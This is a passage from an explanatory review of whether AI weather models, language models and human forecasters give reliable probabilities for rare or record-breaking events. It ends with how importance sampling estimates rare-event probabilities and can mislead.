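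Neither addition solves the extrapolation problem. About one observation in 40 exceeds the threshold, and Wessel and colleagues had too few data to set it much higher. The linear model and the distribution network both output a normal distribution cut off at zero, which has $\xi = 0$ whatever its parameters. Training can widen such a forecast around 12.5 metres per second but cannot give it a power-law tail.

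## Do AI weather models give reliable odds for record-breaking weather?

Weather is the best open test of a learned model's tail probabilities, because forecasts are plentiful and the outcomes arrive within days. Forecasting the world's land twice a day for a year, on a coarse grid of cells 1.5 degrees wide, gives about 4.8 million cases, of which a few thousand break a local heat record. AI weather models can also be compared with strong physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the air. These equations don't change when the weather passes a historical record. An AI weather model is a network trained on about forty years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. Forecasters feed the output back in to look further ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found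 that tiny errors in the starting state grow much faster in physics-based models than in AI models.

Researchers usually compare AI weather models with forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs one detailed forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 others. Most AI models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

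### The case against

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested extrapolation by removing strong tropical storms from the training data. The researchers retrained the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample with sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the samples, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

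The two versions forecast ordinary weather equally well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers made 255 forecasts with each version by running five copies of the network from 51 starting states. Almost all the control forecasts fell below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for Category 5. All 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 for all five days. Anyone who read those forecasts as odds would have put the chance of a Category 5 storm at zero and seen no sign of a problem in their spread. Across the 20 storms, a few forecasts from this version reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

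However, the network could learn from storms in another ocean. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model forecast Category 5 storms there much better than a version trained without strong storms from any ocean, though not as well as one trained on all the data. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which had stayed in the training data, did not help, and the researchers think this is because different physics drives them. A local record may therefore be easier to forecast than this experiment suggests if similar weather has occurred elsewhere. The test was also severe because it required a jump from Category 2 to Category 5.

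*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses real records instead. It counts a 2020 value as a record if it went beyond the most extreme ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The paper compares the physics-based model HRES on these records with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, each of which forecasts a single value.

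The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). Its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI models forecast too few records, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. They expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, because these learn from the same data. In June 2026, Dumé reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the team had begun to test this.

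### How a perfect forecast can fall short

Other researchers have now published such tests, and their results mostly favour the AI models. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also argue that the earlier shortfall is partly to be expected from single-value forecasts. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extreme ones. Even a perfect forecast of this kind falls short if the evaluator looks only at outcomes above a threshold, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Raising the threshold removes the mildest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall cannot shrink.

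For example, suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best single-value forecast is 38°C. On days like this, that forecast is too low by an average of 3.1 degrees when the temperature passes 40°C, 4.7 degrees when it passes 42°C, and 6.6 degrees when it passes 44°C. The error grows almost in a straight line, much like the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attributed to a cap. Yet a forecaster who reported the whole bell curve would have given the correct probabilities of passing those three temperatures, which are 16%, 2.3% and 0.13%.

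Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and made other checks. One used only cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

The argument also doesn't explain why HRES fell less short of the records than the perfect forecast would. If HRES were simply one random draw from the possible outcomes, its average would equal the perfect forecast's, and the two would fall equally short. One reason for the difference, at least for heat, may be that HRES forecasts records too often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the earlier study's lead author, counted HRES's hits and false alarms in 2022. HRES forecast 1.52 heat records for every one that occurred. It missed 47% of the real ones, and 65% of those it forecast did not happen. Aurora, an AI model, forecast 0.38 records for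 every one that occurred. It missed 73%, but only 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms.

HRES therefore does better than the AI models if the evaluator looks only at days when a record was broken. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, since it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss. The researchers also assessed the information in each model's forecasts separately from their calibration. The models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration. For cold and wind, HRES forecast about the right number of records and the AI models forecast far too few, so the shortfall in the AI forecasts is real. But it mostly reflects how often a single forecast value breaks the record, which is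 a poor guide to the probability that the actual weather will.

### Forecasting the records of 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested probabilities directly by comparing ECMWF's ensemble with four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2, and GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. The forecasts covered land outside Antarctica in 2022, two to ten days ahead.

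They defined a record for each grid cell and calendar month as the most extreme ERA5 value from 1979 to 2021. To compare places with different climates, they measured how far a new value $x$ went beyond the old record $r$ in units of local variability:

$$d = \frac{x - r}{s}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of that month's highest values, one from each of the 43 years. For cold records, they used the lowest values and reversed the sign. They called $d$ the record depth. If the July record is 40°C and $s$ is 1.5°C, a temperature of 43°C has a depth of 2.

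For each depth $k$, the researchers scored forecasts of values beyond the threshold $r + ks$. They used the Brier score to assess the forecast probability of passing the threshold, and the threshold-weighted CRPS to also assess the forecast of how far beyond it the outcome would go. Both scores included every case, even those without a record. The ensembles had between 32 and 64 members, and estimating a probability from so few members adds random error, so the researchers removed the average effect of this error from the scores. For the Brier score, they subtracted $p(1-p)/(M-1)$, where $p$ is the share of the $M$ members beyond the threshold.

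The table shows how much lower (better) the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Negative numbers mean the AI model did worse.

| Record type | Depth 0, 2 days ahead | Depth 0, 10 days ahead | Depth 2, 2 days ahead | Depth 2, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% | 55% to 62% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% | 20% to 42% | U-Cast −4%, others better |
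| Wind | GenCast-mini −29%, others 16% to 19% | GenCast-mini worse, others better | GenCast-mini −37%, others better | ArchesWeatherGen better, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 −5%, GenCast-mini worse |

The AI models' advantage shrank at longer lead times. For heat, it grew with the margin by which the old record was broken, the opposite of what we would expect if the models' forecasts were capped near that record. For cold, the advantage mostly persisted at larger margins, and for wind it depended on the model. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 21% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble for the wind records broken by the largest margins, ten days ahead.

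All these percentages are relative to one competing model. Historical data provide no simple baseline because no past value exceeds the record, which makes the observed frequency of record-breaking values zero.

### Good scores with the wrong totals

A model can score better than another and still give the wrong probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues also compared how many records each system forecast with how many occurred, with the ratio inverted so that a value above 1 means that the system forecast too many. For heat records with a depth of at least 2, two days ahead, the ratio was 8.3 for ECMWF's ensemble, 2.5 for GenCast-mini, 2.2 for U-Cast, 0.68 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen. All four AI models scored more than 50% better than ECMWF's ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS, but none forecast the right number of records. Part of their growing advantage in heat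 is therefore due to ECMWF's ensemble forecasting far too many deep records.

Most of the improvement for these records came from days when no such record occurred. On days when a deep heat record did occur, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini had worse threshold-weighted scores than ECMWF's ensemble. Avoiding false alarms matters in forecasting rare events, but it would not reassure someone who mainly needs a warning before the worst heat. For cold, all four AI models scored better than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead on the deep records that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's average penalty on them was about half the ensemble's.

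Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 gave the most extreme wind records 5.3 times too much total probability, and GenCast-mini gave them 6.9 times too much.

### Record heat and tropical cyclones

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of heat in 2022, up to five days ahead and on a finer grid. They compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble. Weather services usually correct an ensemble's errors before issuing a forecast, so the researchers also tested ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which fits a normal distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble.

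For the probability of a heat record three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the raw ensemble's, compared with 21% for WeatherGen and 14% for the corrected ensemble. The AI models were also well calibrated in the tail. WeatherNext 2's total probability was about 3% too high and WeatherGen's about 5% too high, while the raw ensemble's was 32% too low and the corrected ensemble's 39% too high. When a record fell, the AI models also forecast its size reliably. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the raw ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI models.

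Van Velthoven and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted too many deep heat records. Their finding and the results above may both be correct, although they seem to conflict, because the two studies looked at different depths and a forecast system can predict too few moderate records and too many enormous ones. The studies also used different grids and checked the forecasts against different datasets.

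Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. The researchers converted each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability density map, then compared the density at the storm's actual position. For 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90%, and GenCast did better on 78%. Both also located the strongest winds more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, but they tended to underestimate peak winds, and their ensemble spread was miscalibrated.

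AI models can beat ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting extreme weather, and WeatherNext 2 did so in all three comparisons of ensembles. The advantage is clearest for temperature and storm paths, and less certain for strong winds. The cyclone study doesn't test the odds that a cyclone will form, because Chalumeau and colleagues selected only cyclones that had occurred. Testing those odds would also require forecasts for times when no cyclone formed.

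### When the reference data disagree

Researchers usually check global forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, because many places have no weather station. They can use ERA5 or the starting state of each HRES forecast, which ECMWF produces with a newer model and at a finer resolution than ERA5. The two datasets match fairly well for ordinary weather but often differ on records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 were in both.

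The choice of reference dataset can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the single-value forecasts for 2020, using a fixed set of ERA5 heat records and changing only the dataset from which they calculated the errors. Two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was 1.4°C against both ERA5 and HRES's own starting states, while HRES's was 2.3°C against ERA5 but 0.9°C against its starting states. Zhang and colleagues had followed the common practice of checking each model against its own kind of data. They also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on the HRES data alone, and HRES did better there too. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so the AI models' weakness on wind does not seem to come from the choice of reference.

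The AI ensembles' results also depend on the reference. Three of the four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat records when the reference was ERA5, which they had learned from. When the reference was HRES data, they generally lost at depth 0 but regained the advantage for deeper records in almost every comparison. WeatherNext 2, which had been fine-tuned on HRES data, had much better overall temperature scores than ECMWF's ensemble against that reference. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, the two operational models lost most of their advantage when the reference was ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble gave better probabilities of a record at some lead times.

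Weather station measurements are a more independent check, although both reconstructions use them. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. But about half the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, far more than in the comparison with the HRES data. Part of the difference may arise because each forecast covers a whole grid cell, while a station measures one point. Good calibration on a grid may not carry over to the odds for a particular place.

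### The size of the probabilities tested

These studies can only check probabilities higher than the rates at which the events occur. In the data used by Van Velthoven and colleagues, heat records occurred in about one case in 940 (5,129 cases), cold records in about one in 2,900, and wind records in about one in 1,600. At a depth of 2, cold and wind records each occurred in about one case in 24,000, and heat records in about one in 170,000. The heat rate at that depth is based on only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

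These are base rates, but a forecast issued two days before a heatwave can give a record a probability of 30% or more, and a good score can come mostly from such forecasts. None of these studies checked whether events given a probability near one in a thousand happened about that often.

Counting ensemble members cannot produce very small nonzero probabilities. The smallest possible value above zero is 3.1% with 32 members, 2% with 50 and 1.6% with 64. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and a 50-member ensemble samples from the right distribution. In 95% of cases, no member shows the event and the forecast is zero. In the other 5%, the forecast is at least 2%, which is at least twenty times too high. These errors cancel out over many cases, so the average forecast can be correct even though every individual forecast is wrong. By the rule of three, a count of zero out of 50 is compatible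 with a model probability of up to about 6%.

Fitting a smooth curve to the ensemble members gives probabilities below 2%, but these depend on which curve is used. The normal distribution in the corrected ECMWF ensemble, for example, gave records too much probability. The alternative is to run more members, but estimating a probability of 0.1% to within 10% takes about 100,000 of them, unless researchers steer the simulations towards extremes. Chalumeau and colleagues needed about a minute on one chip for each 15-day run of FourCastNet 3, the fastest AI model they ran themselves. At that speed, 100,000 runs would take 70 days on one chip or less than two hours on a thousand. This would measure the model's own probability accurately, but it would not correct errors in the tail of the model's distribution. When a version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical storms was used to forecast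 Hurricane Lee, all 255 forecasts were wrong in the same way, and there is little reason to think that 100,000 would have done better.

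## Are the small probabilities that language models state reliable?

A language model can write out a probability for almost any event, even one that has never happened. Wagner and Abend recommend using this written probability rather than reading one from the model's token probabilities. However, the written probability is useful only if it matches how often such events occur.

Researchers usually check these forecasts with questions from forecasting sites or prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They pick events that happened after the model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised the answers. Most of the questions are about events with a fair chance of happening, such as election results and football matches, so the benchmarks contain much less evidence about forecasts near zero than you would expect from their size.

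### Forecasts below 10%

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the exchange Kalshi, which together contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when its forecast was below 10% or above 90%. This is encouraging, but each model received the current market prices along with recent news, so a low forecast may partly reflect the traders' judgement. Many of the questions also come in sets, such as one for each of the 30 teams that might win the American basketball championship, and a model could be perfectly calibrated on that set by giving every team the base rate of 3.3%.

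*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared 12 models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It found them "decently well-calibrated" on events they gave less than a 10% chance, and overconfident on events they forecast as likely. The main set had 334 questions. Even if a model gave a third of them forecasts below 10%, averaging 5%, perfect calibration would mean that only five or six of those events happened.

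A smaller benchmark gave a worse result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 Kalshi questions. Each model had to answer yes or no, then give its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes". The table shows the forecasts below 10%, how often each model answered "no", and how often its number was below 50.

| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Share that came true | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 |
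|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 20.0% | 204 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0% | 231 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 26.3% | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 35.6% | 228 | 117 |

The last two columns should be nearly equal, because a model that answers "no" should give "yes" less than a 50% chance. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was apparently reporting its confidence in its own answer. This confusion probably explains much of GPT-5.2's calibration error of 0.395, from which Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. If we read the numbers as confidence in its answers, GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%, a gap of 15 points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have mixed the two scales, so only Claude's row is easy to interpret. Those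 three models' numbers near zero are probably still chances of "yes", since a model would hardly report 4% confidence in its own answer.

Claude gave low probabilities to 36 events. Based on those probabilities, about two of the events should have happened, but seven did. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 200 tries, so this is probably not bad luck. But with so few forecasts, the true rate for events Claude rates as unlikely could be from about 8% to 36%.

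Newer models have not clearly done better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them news or prices. On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, by 0.009. A base-rate score of 0.216 means that the less common answer was right in about a third of cases, so these scores mostly measure skill on questions whose outcomes were fairly uncertain.

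### Why 1% and 0.01% look the same

Good calibration on forecasts below 10% mostly tells us about forecasts of a few percent, because a bin that wide can hide large errors in the smallest forecasts. Suppose a model correctly gives 80 events a 5% chance each, but gives a 0.01% chance to each of 20 others whose true chance is 1%. We should expect 4.2 events, and the forecasts imply about 4.0, so the model looks well calibrated.

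A separate bin for the lowest forecasts helps only if it contains enough of them. By the rule of three, showing that a group of events has a probability below 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases without a single occurrence. Yang and colleagues had more than 30,000 questions, but only some were about very unlikely events, and questions about the same championship are not independent.

The Brier score is also a poor test of small probabilities, because forecasting 0.01% when the true probability is 1% worsens the expected score by only about a ninetieth of the small difference between the two Opus models.

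### When more capable models do worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studies the tails of language models' forecasts by asking for distributions instead of single probabilities. For each future quantity, a model gave five values, including a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile one time in ten. The paper reports a serious problem even in these one-in-ten tails, which are far less extreme than one-in-a-thousand events.

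They ranked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, by an index of general capability and scored each model's forecasts with the CRPS. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if a more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

One set of questions came from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. The researchers paused a game between computer players, gave the language models a long report on the world so far, and asked about a civilisation, such as the size of its treasury or population, at seven later points in the game. The correlation between how capable the models were and how well they forecast was +0.67 at the nearest point and −0.42 at the furthest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation was negative for all four quantities that often shrink in this game, though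 only the one for the treasury was statistically significant by itself. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score, which seldom falls for long.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. They gave the models 60 days of rising case numbers, without saying what the numbers were, and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. In a control experiment, the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar sudden drop, and the correlation was +0.61. A drop alone therefore doesn't cause the problem. It seems to require accelerating growth that later stops, although the researchers did not test accelerating growth that continues.

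More capable models are better at recognising exponential growth, and they extrapolate it further. This mainly raises their 90th percentile, while their 10th percentile stays about as accurate as that of weaker models. The CRPS penalty for the 90th percentile is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each unit the outcome is below it. If there are 1,000 cases, the penalty is 450 for a 90th percentile of 500 and 99,900 for one of a million.

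The 90th percentiles were usually too low. For the game's four shrinking quantities, only 61% of outcomes at the furthest point fell below them, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90% but scored worse, because the forecasts that overshot did so by enormous amounts.

The same thing happened with real measles data, which were weekly case counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The 1,339 series each covered one season in one state and were not selected for severity. The models saw 12 weeks of counts and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The correlation was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the forecasts' 90th percentile, so most forecasts were far too low. Yet the average score depended heavily on a few forecasts that were extremely high. Three Mistral models of middling capability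 had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while o4-mini and some other more capable models averaged over 100,000. Without the Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks shrank from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant, so the measles result is weaker evidence than the result from simulated epidemics.

The researchers also found negative correlations for Covid-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 American cities and consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. But they chose these examples because the growth had ended in a break, so the results can't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use. They found no such pattern for influenza, which grows less explosively.

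An evaluator using the Brier score at a single threshold would have missed all this. When Merrill and colleagues converted the game forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a typical value, the correlation with capability was +0.50. For measles at 16 weeks, it was positive at all nine thresholds they tried. The Brier score penalizes a forecast by at most 1, however absurd its 90th percentile is, so more capable models score better by getting the direction right.

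Which score matters more depends on the decision. The more capable models would be better for a health official who only needs the chance that cases will exceed the number of hospital beds, but they might be much worse for one who orders enough vaccine to cover the 90th percentile of forecast cases.

A comparison of four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests that both model size and training contribute to forecast error. The versions were the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, excluding the most extreme series, the average CRPS was about 3,100 for the smaller text predictor and 3.6 × 10¹⁶ for the larger assistant. The simulated populations had at most a million people. The models saw only numbers and couldn't have known this limit, but a cautious forecaster would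 still have allowed for the possibility that growth would stop.

### Does it help to know the subject?

Merrill and colleagues tested this by telling the models what the numbers represented. Naming the country and start date of each Covid-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Part of this change may come from memory, since the models' training data probably described how the pandemic developed in each country. Naming the subject also removed the negative correlation for house prices and weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics, but it made no difference for hyperinflation.

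The measles experiment included a milder hint, a single sentence that identified the numbers as data on a communicable disease without giving dates or places. With this hint, the correlation among the 23 models compared went from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. A vague warning that the trend might not continue had no clear effect on the forecasts for Covid-19 or hyperinflation, but it somewhat improved those for house prices.

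The models failed on hyperinflation despite usually recognising the crises. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to each country's economy at the time, 46 of 48 answers identified the crisis. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times higher than the actual outcome.

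Most of these experiments used the models' lowest reasoning settings. The researchers reran part of the measles test on three strong models with more reasoning, and the long-range scores hardly changed. In the game, the negative correlation was, if anything, stronger among the many models that reasoned by default.

### Words and round numbers

Chatbots often describe risks in words, and "very unlikely" could mean 5% or one in a million. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models gave for 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people did. If a chatbot calls a side effect unlikely, a patient may therefore assume a lower probability than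 the chatbot would give for that word.

The mismatch is on the order of percentage points, which is too imprecise for tail probabilities. The experiment also required whole numbers from 0 to 100, so a model could not express anything between 0 and 1%. It would have to report both one in a thousand and one in a billion as either 0%, meaning impossible, or a number at least ten times too high.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether models use words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average difference of 4.5 points between the two numbers. Some small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. Across 150 trials based on 26 different starting numbers, GPT-5.4 returned only nine different values and Claude Opus 4.5 returned 15. If a user is given a forecast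 as a word instead of a number, most of the information in a small probability is lost.

People round their probabilities too. Lu cites research by Mellers and colleagues (2015) in which typical forecasters tended to give multiples of 10%, while the best ones used single percentage points. But even rounding to the nearest percent turns every probability below 0.5% into zero.

### Language models as risk panels

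Some researchers want to use language models for risk assessments that normally require a panel of experts. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a quantity separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each assigned a different professional role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer.

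The true values of most such risks are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on a quantity they could check, the rate at which AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's success rate and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, much better than guessing the average of the other agents. An error of five points is small for a success rate of 40%, but it would make an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand risk useless. The test can't show whether the panels would be more precise for such small risks. The panellists also gave a plausible range for each estimate, but these ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

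Risk analysts often reach small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If a disaster requires six steps, each with a 10% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is one in a million. A panel could estimate each step's probability within the range that Lorenz and Fritz tested, but the errors would multiply. If every estimate is 10% and the true values are all 5%, the true probability of disaster is one in 64 million. If the true values are all 15%, it is about one in 88,000.

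Averaging over the panel might not remove such errors, because its members all use the same model. In one comparison, discussion reduced the average difference between roles played by the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 points, but reduced the difference between two models playing the same role only from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by how much different models disagree and by the spread of estimates before discussion.

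The panels often agreed with human experts, but less so on questions that required extrapolation. Both models' median estimates of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels in 2050 under strong warming were about half the experts' median. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody can yet know which estimates for 2300 are right, and agreement with experts would not show that the models were right, because people also find very small probabilities and distant events hard to judge.

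### How well do people do?

On ordinary questions, good human forecasters are hard to match, but comparing them with language models requires care. Lu reports that experts far outperformed o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.135. But the experts' score is a median over questions, while o3's appears to be an average. The experts' average, on a subset of the questions, was 0.157.

When people estimate very small probabilities, the way they are asked can affect their answers more than their expertise does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which specialists took part alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

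The organisers also surveyed the public. A reader pointed out in a comment on the announcement that people who had to answer in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The reader attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the numbers a question brings to mind. Percentages bring to mind values between 1 and 99, while people mostly meet odds in connection with lotteries and other remote chances. Another reader suspected that examples of very rare events would influence people more than the odds format itself, and suggested testing percentages with rare examples against odds with common ones.

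An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because specialists mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the first reader objected that even a much smaller effect could change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Until someone tests specialists in both formats, the specialists' 6% should not count as a precise measurement of what they believe. The employee also said that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied" and that the institute had begun a project on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's later post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving such forecasts as forthcoming.

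That post scores the tournament's forecasts on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They had also given chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved on three other tests. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000. But they all depended on how fast AI would improve, so a single mistake about that could explain why all four forecasts were too low. Multiplying small probabilities as if the events were independent can therefore make people far too confident, even when each forecast looks reasonable.

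Many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a simple rule that predicted no change was more accurate than the typical individual participant. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer either high or low estimates of the chance of extinction.

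## How does importance sampling measure rare events, and how can it mislead?

In importance sampling, researchers change a simulation so that a rare event happens often, then correct for the change. They call the altered distribution the proposal distribution. With this method, they can often measure a probability of one in a million to within 10% from a few hundred or a few thousand simulated trials, instead of the 100 million that naive (purely random) sampling needs. It works extremely well when they know all the ways the event can happen, but if they have missed one, the estimate can be far too low and still have small error bars.

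### Reweighting

Let $p(x)$ be the real probability density of a scenario $x$, let $q(x)$ be its density under the proposal, and let $A$ be the set of scenarios in which the event happens. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$P(A) = \int_A p(x)\,dx = \int_A \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The last expression is an average over draws from $q$. The researcher therefore draws $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$ and calculates

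$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in A\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If the proposal makes a scenario a thousand times more common than it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The first equation also shows that the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated runs is exactly $P(A)$. The only condition is that $q(x)$ must be positive for every scenario in $A$ that can really happen.

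The ideal proposal is the real distribution restricted to the event, $q^*(x) = p(x)/P(A)$ inside $A$ and zero elsewhere. Every draw then has a weight of exactly $P(A)$, so a single draw gives the answer without error. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this proposal perfect but unattainable, because its formula contains $P(A)$, the probability researchers want to estimate. In practice, they try to choose a proposal close to it.

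### A sampler that works

Suppose $Z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the event is $Z > 5$. Its probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so naive sampling needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws for a relative error of 10%.

A natural proposal is a normal distribution centred at 5, which puts half of its draws inside the event. The weight is the ratio of the two densities,

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5 - 5x}.$$

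A draw at exactly 5 counts as 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ of an event, and draws further out count as less. The average squared contribution of a draw is about 6.7 times $P(A)^2$, so the variance of a contribution is about 5.7 times $P(A)^2$. A relative error of 10% therefore takes $5.7/0.1^2$, or about 570 draws. Naive sampling needs about 600,000 times as many.

### The same sampler with a second region

Suppose the event also happens when $Z$ is below −4.8. This second region is slightly less extreme and therefore more likely, and the total probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The same sampler still gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with an error bar of about 10%. This estimate is nearly four times too low because the sampler draws from a normal distribution centred at 5, which produces a value below −4.8 only about once in 2 × 10²² draws.

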